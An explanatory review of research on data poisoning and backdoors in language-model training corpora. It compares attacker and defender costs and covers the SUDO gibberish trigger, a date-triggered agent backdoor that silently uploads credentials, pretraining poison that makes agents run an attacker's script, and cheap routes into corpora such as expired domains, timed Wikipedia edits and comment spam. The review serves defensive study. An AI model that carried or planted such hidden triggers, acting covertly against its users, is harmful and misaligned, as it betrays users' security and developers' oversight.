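# The cost of planting poisoned data or backdoors in training corpora compared with the cost of finding them

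## What it means to compare the cost of planting and finding poison

Data poisoning is an attack on an AI system through its training data. Someone puts text or images where developers collect that data, and the resulting model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a simple case. A web page opens with ordinary prose, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and several hundred fragments of random gibberish. A crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) saves the page, it passes through the developer's cleaning steps, and a language model trains on it. If enough such pages get in, the model writes normally until the bracketed word appears in its input, and then it produces gibberish. A site owner could then put the bracketed word on certain pages to make models useless for reading them.

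Two papers each provide evidence for part of this route. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the experiments behind Anthropic's account and found that 250 such documents were enough for every model they tried, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). However, they put the documents directly into the training data, and they state that they do not show an end-to-end attack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, provide evidence for the earlier part of the route. They studied pages that website owners generate to obstruct AI crawlers, and found some of them in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one in FineWeb, a released training dataset. Those pages carried no trigger phrase, and Zhang and colleagues did not show that the pages changed any model.

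Writing 250 poisoned pages costs very little. A developer's cost of finding them is harder to estimate, partly because "finding" covers several different jobs.

### How a page becomes training data

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for assembling a current training corpus, the body of text a model trains on. The developer started with 245 billion raw web pages from outside providers and a selected part of Common Crawl. It extracted the text from each page with a parser and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. Small classifiers sorted these by subject (mathematics, code, science, and other English text). The developer then removed near-duplicates and filtered each subject separately. Together with code and scientific documents from other sources, this came to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (words or pieces of words). Beam trained on 23.8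 trillion tokens because the developer used some of the material more than once.

Exact deduplication would reduce an attacker's 250 identical pages to one. Repetition during training would help the attacker. Beam trained on its code data 2.3 times on average, so a poisoned document in that portion would probably have counted more than once.

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using example conversations and scores on tasks it attempts. Beam also had a "midtraining" stage between the two, on more carefully chosen data. Poison in the pretraining corpus can affect users only if its effect persists through the later stages, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors would.

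At Reflection AI, small classifiers scored all 97 billion documents. The larger judge models, which come nearest to reading a page, graded only a random sample of some thousands of documents per subject, and the developer used those grades to tune its filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) call such datasets "beyond what humans can scrutinize" and point out that developers design quality filters to remove bad writing, with no adversary in mind. Zhang and colleagues tested a public curation pipeline on output from a service that generates deliberately faulty code, and the pipeline let it through almost as readily as real source code. The pipeline sorted documents by their form without checking whether they were correct.

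### Where an attacker can get in

The public web is the most open route into a training corpus. An attacker can publish a page, buy an expired domain that a dataset still points to, or leave comments on other people's sites. None of this requires contact with the developer, but the attacker can't control whether a crawler visits the page or whether a filter keeps it.

Poison placed on crowdsourced sites such as Wikipedia is more likely to enter a training corpus, since developers are known to use these sites. But the sites are small, and an edit to Wikipedia has to get past other editors. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus that Graf and colleagues use for comparison.

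Post-training data often comes from outside contractors who write or grade example conversations. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate this workforce. They add that researchers have done much less work on whether this is feasible than on whether poisoning the web is.

An insider, such as an employee with access to the training data, could bypass the crawl and the filters but would run a much greater risk of discovery. The closest case in the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), is an attacker who controls the training environment or the source code of the training algorithm. NIST calls building models that withstand this sort of supply-chain attack a critical open problem.

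### Poison, backdoor and trigger

A poisoned example is a document, image or training pair that an attacker placed or altered to change what a model learns. Because this definition depends on intent, some real cases are borderline. Many of the pages that Zhang and colleagues traced came from "tarpits", programs that serve a crawler endless linked pages of generated text. Their immediate purpose is to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth.

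A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The word, phrase or pattern that activates it is the trigger, and the condition that decides whether an input counts as a trigger is the trigger rule. In the SUDO case the phrase and the rule are practically the same, but the two can differ. NIST describes triggers that change with the input they appear in, and face-recognition systems that researchers poisoned so that an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, activated the backdoor. Someone who found one photograph that worked would have found a trigger but might still be wrong about the rule.

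This condition keeps backdoors hidden. A developer who tests a model on standard questions will almost certainly never type the trigger, so the model will pass. In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that resembled the trigger. These mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so even a tester who came close to the trigger would usually have missed the backdoor.

Other poisoning has no trigger. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured whether the models came to prefer it. Anyone who asks a model about the two brands can see a preference planted this way. It is harder to think of asking, and then to tell whether the preference came from an attacker or from an opinion already common on the web.

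An attacker may also want to degrade the whole model. NIST calls this availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable, because the damage shows in the performance metrics that developers already monitor. An attack that makes the model produce gibberish only after a trigger is a backdoor, even if the aim is sabotage, and those metrics stay normal.

### Four jobs for the defender

A developer who suspects that pages like the SUDO page have got into its corpus may only want to know whether poison is present. NIST describes methods of checking for it by inspecting the finished model before release. One method trains a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which requires thousands of specially made models as training examples. Researchers can make that many small image classifiers, but pretraining Beam took 6,144 top-end GPUs (the specialised chips on which models train)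 nearly four weeks, so nobody could train thousands of models on that scale.

A developer who learns that poison is present still has to find which documents to delete. That means either scoring each document before training, or waiting until a deployed model misbehaves and tracing the behaviour back to its source, which NIST calls poison forensics. According to NIST, screening before training works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, but 250 poisoned pages among Beam's 97 billion would be only about one in 390 million.

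Recovering the trigger rule is a separate task that doesn't require the corpus. In a method known as trigger inversion, the defender searches for an input that sets off the suspected behaviour in the trained model. This requires computation and a guess about what the trigger looks like. Early methods assumed a fixed pattern in a fixed place, so they are of little use against a rule that depends on meaning or context.

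Finally, the defender may only want to remove the poison's effect. It can prune parts of the network, train the model further on clean data, or pretrain again from scratch. Some of these steps are possible without knowing the trigger or the poisoned documents, though the defender then has no simple way to check that they worked. Pretraining again is the most drastic remedy. It costs as much as the first time and helps only if the new corpus is clean.

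Finishing one job can leave almost no work for another. A developer who knows the phrase can search the corpus for every page that contains it, and a developer who stumbles on one poisoned page can read the phrase off it. But this doesn't always work. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), whose poisoned models learned responses to specific prompts that never appeared in the corpus, so there was no phrase to search for.

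Different people also do these jobs. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the trained parameters for others to download. Someone who downloads such a model without its training data can inspect it, search it for triggers and retrain it, but can't check the training documents. Most of the methods in NIST's survey come from work on image classifiers with fixed triggers, so their costs are at best a rough guide to a language-model developer's costs.

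### How to count the cost

Money is the obvious measure of cost. The best-known figure comes from 2023, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that about $60 would have bought enough expired domains to poison 0.01% of either of two large image-and-caption datasets. Zhang and colleagues still cite this figure. It covers only access to a small part of a dataset. It doesn't include the cost of making the poison work, and it isn't an estimate of the price of a backdoor in a current model.

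A second measure is the poison count, *k*, which is the absolute number of poisoned examples in the corpus, as distinct from the poisoning rate, their share of the whole. An attacker on the open web has to plant more than *k* pages, because most pages never reach the final corpus. If each page has a probability *p* of being included (the inclusion probability), the attacker needs about *k*/*p* attempts. For example, if one page in a thousand is included, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus takes about 250,000 attempts.

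The defender also loses the clean examples that a filter throws away. Reflection AI found that a widely used set of filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens, about 1.8 trillion in all, from the technical web text in Beam's corpus. Those filters target low quality, and a filter for poison might behave quite differently. But a developer who makes its filters stricter on suspicion alone can lose a lot of good data.

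The defender does most of the computation. An attacker who only writes pages needs almost none. An attacker who wants to test the attack first has to train a model, and training the largest one in the experiments of Graf and colleagues, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours on four multi-GPU machines.

What each side knows about the other is the hardest part of the comparison to measure. The attacker Graf and colleagues describe does not know which pages a developer will crawl, but can run the publicly released filtering tools to see what passes. Developers who publish their data sources and tools make this easier. The defender may not know that there is an attack, let alone what behaviour to look for.

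These measures convert only roughly into one another. Better knowledge of a developer's sources raises *p*, which reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. Anthropic argues that access, more than the number of poisoned documents, was always the attacker's main constraint, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

Even an exact conversion of both costs into the same unit would not show whether the attacker or the defender wins. Beam's pretraining run comes to roughly four million GPU-hours at most. Suppose a check of the corpus added one percent to that, some 40,000 GPU-hours. The check would cost many times more than a sixty-dollar attack, but the developer could still easily afford it. If it caught the poison, the attack would fail despite being far cheaper than the defence. But if no known method recovers a certain kind of trigger,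 a large budget does not help the defender, and the ratio of the two costs does not predict the outcome. The comparison therefore has to include what each side can afford and what the money buys, and the answer may be different for a large laboratory than for a university group or someone who has just downloaded the model.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the overall advantage. Graf and colleagues think attacks are practical and take little effort, and that the corpora are too large for anyone to vet. Souly and colleagues add that attacks get easier as training datasets grow. Anthropic, writing about the same experiments as Souly and colleagues, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then examine both the data and the model.

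## Training experiments on how many poisoned examples a model needs

Attacks get easier as training corpora grow if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough whatever the model's size, because a bigger crawl has more places to put them. If an attacker instead has to supply a fixed share of the text, the work grows with the corpus, and the largest developers are fairly safe. Researchers can test which is true by poisoning a corpus and training models on it.

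### The older assumption of a fixed share

Until late 2025, researchers who studied pretraining poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang group that studied crawler traps) set this share at 0.1%. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters and planted several behaviours, including gibberish after a trigger and compliance with harmful requests. According to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset), but the backdoor for harmful requests mostly did not.

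A tenth of a percent of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues later used. In a corpus the size of Beam's, it would be about 8 million documents. On this assumption, poisoning a leading developer's model from the open web looks close to impractical.

Yiming Zhang and colleagues could not test whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents, because they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. A 0.1% share was therefore the same number of documents for every model.

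### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by keeping the number fixed while the corpus grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

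The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor from the SUDO example. The researchers chose it partly because it can be detected straight after pretraining, unlike a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since a model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations (roughly, how improbable each token is). An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded.

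Models of every size reliably learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. With 250, the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share more than 20 times smaller.

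The figure of 250 is only a rough threshold because Souly and colleagues tested just three counts. The true minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250. Anthropic's published charts of the same runs narrow the range a little. The output of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to degrade after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and that of the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250, so the larger models needed, if anything, slightly fewer.

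The runs with half and double the usual data are the clearest test because they differ only in the amount of clean text. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. But that is only a fourfold range, and nobody has run the experiment at the scale of a current commercial model. Beam trained on about ninety times as many tokens as the largest model in these experiments. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

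### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia instead of pretraining a model from scratch. Pythia is an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). The new training mixtures had poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

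They also tested whether a model is harder to poison once it has read more clean text. They took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost the end, and trained each one on batches of only poisoned examples. (A model adjusts its weights once per batch.) After four batches, all three had learned to switch language.

At 1,024 examples per batch, however, four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Concentrating the poison in so few batches probably used more examples than necessary, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of gibberish with German. They do show that the number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour and with how the poison is spread out, even if it hardly changes with the size of the corpus.

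Fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets and takes fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

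They fitted an equation to these GPT-3.5 results. With *n* for the number of training examples and *k* for the poison count, it is:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/*n*, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 10%, which brings the rate closer to 1. Dataset size, *n*, has only a very weak effect, because the number of poisoned examples, *k*, required for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. For an 80% success rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required count by about a sixth. The equation fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't contain *n*. The researchers caution that many other equations would fit the same data, so both equations describe the range they tested and are a poor guide to corpora of trillions of tokens.

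The learning rate and the position of the poison mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. In Llama, poison worked best when it was scattered evenly through the training data. When it all came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed mostly erased its effect. When it all came at the end, 100 examples were enough but 20 were not. An attacker on the open web controls neither the learning rate nor the position, and so can't know in advance how many examples are needed.

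### Whether the backdoor lasts

To test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the rest of it, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although every version had worked almost perfectly when the clean training began. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

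The clean training helped the attacker in one respect, by making a tester less likely to come across the backdoor by accident. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model produce German too. Further clean training soon corrected this, while the real trigger still worked fairly often.

As a small substitute for realistic post-training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5. But the test was easy for the defender because the fine-tuning data directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose the data so well.

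### Harder behaviours: a hidden command

Language models can easily produce gibberish or German, but an attacker who wants money or access would need a backdoor that does something more useful. Two studies from 2026 tested such backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a backdoor in an AI agent. The agent works normally until the date in its instructions falls in 2026. It then adds a command that uploads the user's credentials, and its reply mentions only the work the user asked for. To find out how much poisoned data this takes, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued the malicious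 command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Successful installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

Their evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker than they suggest. They say that grouping the runs by the share of poisoned examples gives no steady trend. But none of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison installed the backdoor, and 21 of the 24 runs with more than 55% did. The exception to the upward trend is a dip from 22 of 48 runs at 25 to 35% poison to 6 of 17 at 35 to 45%, and with so few runs that could easily be chance. Every run also went through its data twice, so runs with fewer clean examples had fewer training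 steps in which to learn the backdoor. This may partly explain why some poison-heavy runs failed.

Near the threshold, the attack's success depended partly on chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses (the average prediction error that developers monitor) were almost identical, so neither an attacker nor a developer could have told from the loss alone in which runs the attack had worked.

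The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors almost never activated without the trigger. When they did, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the other models often issued the malicious command on ordinary requests. Clean data therefore helped this attacker by teaching the model when not to issue the command. But these clean examples were very well suited to that purpose, because they came from the same pool of conversations as the poisoned ones, with an earlier year in the instructions. A web corpus has plenty of clean text, but little of it would contrast with the poison so exactly.

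A threshold of 750 to 1,000 examples is roughly ten times the 50 to 90 that taught GPT-3.5 to switch language. The harder behaviour may explain the gap, but the experiments also differ in model, training method and trigger. A year is probably a less distinctive trigger than the three invented Latin words that Souly and colleagues used, since the model has to tell 2026 apart from other recent years. Pallakonda and colleagues used one trigger and one malicious command throughout, so their results don't show which difference raised the count.

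The number of poisoned examples hardly matters for the attacker considered in the paper, who trains the agent and publishes it for others to download. That attacker can include a thousand poisoned examples as easily as a hundred. The paper's standard fine-tuning run on this model took about 25 minutes on four GPUs.

### Harder behaviours: backdoors from pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less control. The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining corpus, and wanted the finished agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1%. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages, using example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then automatically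 scored command-line tasks.

The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The experiments also compared poison written as sample conversations with poison written as ordinary prose that states the rule as a fact. The prose worked far better in the 4-billion-parameter model, and all the figures below are for prose.

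Hu and colleagues mainly report how often the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries at the same request. Their reason is that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rate per try is much lower, and it is closer to what other studies mean by attack success rate. These are the rates after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three random seeds:

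| Parameters | File path, once in 32 tries | File path, per try | Rare string, once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Even counted per try, a 51% chance that an agent runs an attacker's script is a serious failure, and post-training did nothing to prevent it. The file-path backdoor even became much stronger after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned the conversational format of the test requests before that stage. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining could easily have underestimated the problem. The result doesn't contradict the small post-training experiment of Souly and colleagues, because none of the clean data here opposed the planted behaviour.

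The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the test requests also differed. The requests with a file path asked the agent to set something up, sometimes with a remote script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and deliberately left out such requests. The trigger-free prompts they describe are also ordinary command-line tasks. The poisoned agents almost never issued the malicious command on those prompts, but this doesn't show whether a setup request with a different path would have set it off.

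Success rose with model size in every comparison of the prose poison, although individual runs varied widely. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models had success rates from 24% to 84% on the file-path test with 32 tries. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but models with 4 billion parameters are much smaller than those that large companies deploy.

Like Yiming Zhang and colleagues, they kept the corpus at one size, so their results don't show whether an agentic backdoor needs a fixed count or a fixed share of poisoned documents. The results do show that the count is high, since 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. They tried smaller amounts only with the rare string, on the 4-billion-parameter model and with a single seed. For that seed, the full amount gave a success rate of 20% in 32 tries, a tenth of it (about 50,000 documents) gave 0.8%, and 2,500 documents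 gave 1.4%. They attributed the higher rate at 2,500 documents than at 50,000 to noise.

Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents of Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of text therefore produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in their experiment but only a very weak agentic backdoor in this one. The weak effect is probably real, because the rate on the same tasks was zero without the trigger. It might satisfy an attacker whose backdoor reaches millions of users, but it is much less reliable than the figure of 250 documents suggests. Nobody has published the equivalent test for the file-path trigger, which might need far fewer documents.

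Writing this much poison is still cheap. Hu and colleagues generated theirs with a commercial language model. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, generating the text of all 500,000 documents would cost about $1,000, and 2,500 documents would cost $5. Testing the attack beforehand is much more expensive. A single pretraining run of the 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. An attacker who skipped the test would have to guess how many documents the attack needs.

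The pretraining evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three pretraining studies described here, and Yiming Zhang co-wrote two. This overlap is no reason to doubt the results, but an independent replication at a larger scale would be very useful. Pallakonda and colleagues are a separate group, but they studied only fine-tuning.

### Why the count might stay nearly constant

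Souly and colleagues suggest that clean text fails to dilute the poison because larger models learn more from each example. When the model and the corpus grow together, the poison makes up a smaller share of the text, but the model needs fewer examples to learn the pattern, and the two effects roughly cancel. The results of Hu and colleagues fit this explanation, since their larger models learned more from the same poison.

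This remains a hypothesis, and it can't be the whole explanation. If clean text strongly diluted the poison and only the growth of the model made up for it, a model of fixed size should need more poisoned examples as its corpus grows. The 600-million-parameter model needed no more over a fourfold range of corpus sizes, and Llama and GPT-3.5 needed barely more over a hundredfold range. Clean text seems to dilute the poison very little, at least when the trigger is a phrase that clean text almost never contains.

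Souly and colleagues' other hypothesis is that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include some poison. They noticed that Pythia needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The weights change only once per batch, so fifty poisoned examples in one batch affect one update, while fifty in separate batches affect fifty. The hypothesis would explain the near-constant count, because a few hundred documents scattered through a large corpus almost always fall into different batches. The number of poisoned steps is then about the same as the number of poisoned documents, however much clean text lies between them.

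Fewer poisoned examples were enough when the learning rate was higher, which fits this idea. But Souly and colleagues leave it as a question for further work, and nobody has tested it directly in pretraining from scratch. Anthropic has remarked that an attacker who can guarantee that one page enters the training data could simply make that page longer. If the number of steps matters most, a single long page would replace many short ones only if the developer cut it into pieces and spread them over different batches.

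### Free access to the corpus

In all of these experiments the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so no crawler had to find it first. Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb after its makers had filtered the web text. They argue that prose which reads like technical documentation would be hard to filter out, which seems plausible, but they did not run their documents through a filter to check. The attacker in *SilentCall* owns the training run and so already has access to the training data.

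The pretraining experiments measure *k* in the *k*/*p* estimate and set the inclusion probability *p* to 1. An attacker on the open web would therefore have to publish at least a few hundred documents to plant even the simplest backdoor, and the actual number depends on what fraction of them ends up in the training data.

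## Field measurements of what it costs to get text into a training corpus

Outside the laboratory, the inclusion probability *p* depends on how the attacker gets text into the corpus. It is close to 1 for someone who owns a web address that the dataset already lists, and roughly 1 in 750 for an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen web page. Most of these figures come from simulations, because planting real poisoned data would risk harming other people's sites and models.

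### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to list what it costs to get data into a training corpus. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has 400 million entries, are lists of web addresses with a caption for each. Their makers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so every developer who uses the list has to download the pictures again, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and anyone can register them. The new owner can serve any picture at the old address, while the caption stays the same.

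Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked those by images per dollar. The $60 figure comes from this ranking. In every dataset, $60 was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images for a year. For LAION-400M, that is 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each.

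The paper's figures for a larger budget are less certain. According to the final text, $1,000 per dataset would buy between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. That range may well be for $10,000, because another version of the paper gives it for that sum and the table in the final version shows only about 0.01% to 0.61% for $1,000.

The bulk price also applies only if the attacker doesn't mind which images they get. Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing chosen images could change a model. They picked ten objects, such as an apple, and for each found 1,000 captions that mentioned it and whose images sat on domains for sale. The domains for all ten objects cost at most $1,000, or up to 10 cents an image. Working in a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced each set of 1,000 images with copies of one unrelated picture and trained an image-and-text model on the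 altered dataset. The model misclassified six of the ten pictures as the planted object. Each picture took up only 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of the share that $60 buys. An attacker with a particular aim therefore pays more per image but needs far fewer images.

A buyer of expired domains reaches only the developers who download the dataset after the purchase. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and logged the visitors for six months. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

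Two of the ten datasets already came with cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints of the images), and the makers of six more added them after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A developer who checks the hashes can discard any image that has changed. The $60 figure is therefore a 2022 price, and it applies only to developers who don't check the hashes.

That price is also for image datasets, whereas developers of language models mostly rely on Common Crawl, which stores each page as it was when the crawler visited. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain that Common Crawl used to visit and wait for the crawler to return. Carlini and colleagues spent 84 cents scanning ten years of the archive's records for such domains. The crawler may not return, however. One of the domains they had bought accounted for more than 90% of the recorded responses, although their error messages may have discouraged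 further visits. They did not test the attack on Common Crawl.

### Timing edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers undo about half of vandalism within five minutes, by Carlini and colleagues' count. But developers train on complete copies of the site, called dumps, because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live pages. In 2022, dumps came out on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is online when the dump program reaches the article, it stays in that dump even if a volunteer removes it a minute later.

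The attacker therefore has to know when the program will reach a given article. In 2022 this was easy to predict because the program copied articles in order of their ID numbers, took nearly a day, and kept almost the same pace each time. An article copied nine hours into one dump would be copied about nine hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within half an hour, with about another half hour of uncertainty in their estimate of the true time. They also examined 18 months of edits, using the wording of edit comments to identify reversions, and found that about a third of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

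An attacker has to edit an article shortly before the dump copies it, so that volunteers have little time to react. Carlini and colleagues estimate that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English dump. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing speed and blocked IP addresses would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. An attacker who wants only 250 documents in the corpus would need about 3,850 timed edits with *p* at 0.065, if the developer's filters kept every article. Volunteers would probably notice that many malicious edits in one day.

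Small languages are often easier targets, partly because a smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and the timing is more predictable. Across the other Wikipedias in the study, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The same amount of poison also makes up a larger share of a small language's text. A megabyte would be a negligible part of Common Crawl. If it passed the filters of CC-100, a multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl, it would be about 0.001% of the English text but 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

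The dump schedule behind these estimates has since changed. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, stopped the mid-month dump in January 2026, and its download page now marks the old dumps as deprecated. The replacement exports come from a stored table of page histories, according to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The 6.5% figure comes from the old dumps, and nobody seems to have repeated the timing measurement on the new exports.

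### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a very small part of a modern corpus. Graf and colleagues looked for a route into the rest of the web and chose comment sections, where an attacker can add text to a page that belongs to someone else. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability as a product of three factors:

*p* = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

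Each factor applies only to the pages that passed the previous step. To measure the first, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of known comment systems and found comments on 3.4%. To measure the second, they replaced real comments in the saved pages with poisoned ones and ran a standard tool that extracts plain text from web pages. The tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

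For the third, they used the filters from Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter, which accepts only English, kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. That leaves 5.5%, and the whole product is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but its own factors support the lower figure.

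By *k*/*p*, an attacker who wants 250 inclusions has to try about 192,000 random pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would write nothing there. If the attacker goes straight to pages with comments, the first factor drops out of *p*, which rises to about 4%, and about 6,300 comments are enough. The comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so writing 6,300 of them would cost about $3 at the price per token that Hu and colleagues assumed for their poison. Posting them is the expensive part, but Graf and colleagues give no price for it.

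The wording of a comment makes little difference to its survival, because the filters are applied to whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. Deduplication had no effect either, because the comments were on 250 different articles, so the pages still differed.

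Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of crawled documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To reach that much of the corpus, though, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it. One crawl from 2022 contained 3.15 billion pages, and 3.4% of that is more than 100 million comments. The estimate of 6,300 comments is more relevant to a real attacker, but it depends heavily on some of the assumptions:

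| Assumption | *p* | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random crawled pages | 0.13% | 192,000 pages |
| Random crawled pages, using only forms that require no account | 0.03% | 820,000 pages |
| Pages with comments | 4.0% | 6,300 comments |
| English pages with comments, other rates unchanged | 9.8% | 2,600 comments |
| Pages with comments, moderators remove nine in ten | 0.4% | 63,000 comments |
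| Pages with comments, matching the total length of 250 long documents | 4.0% | 210,000 comments |

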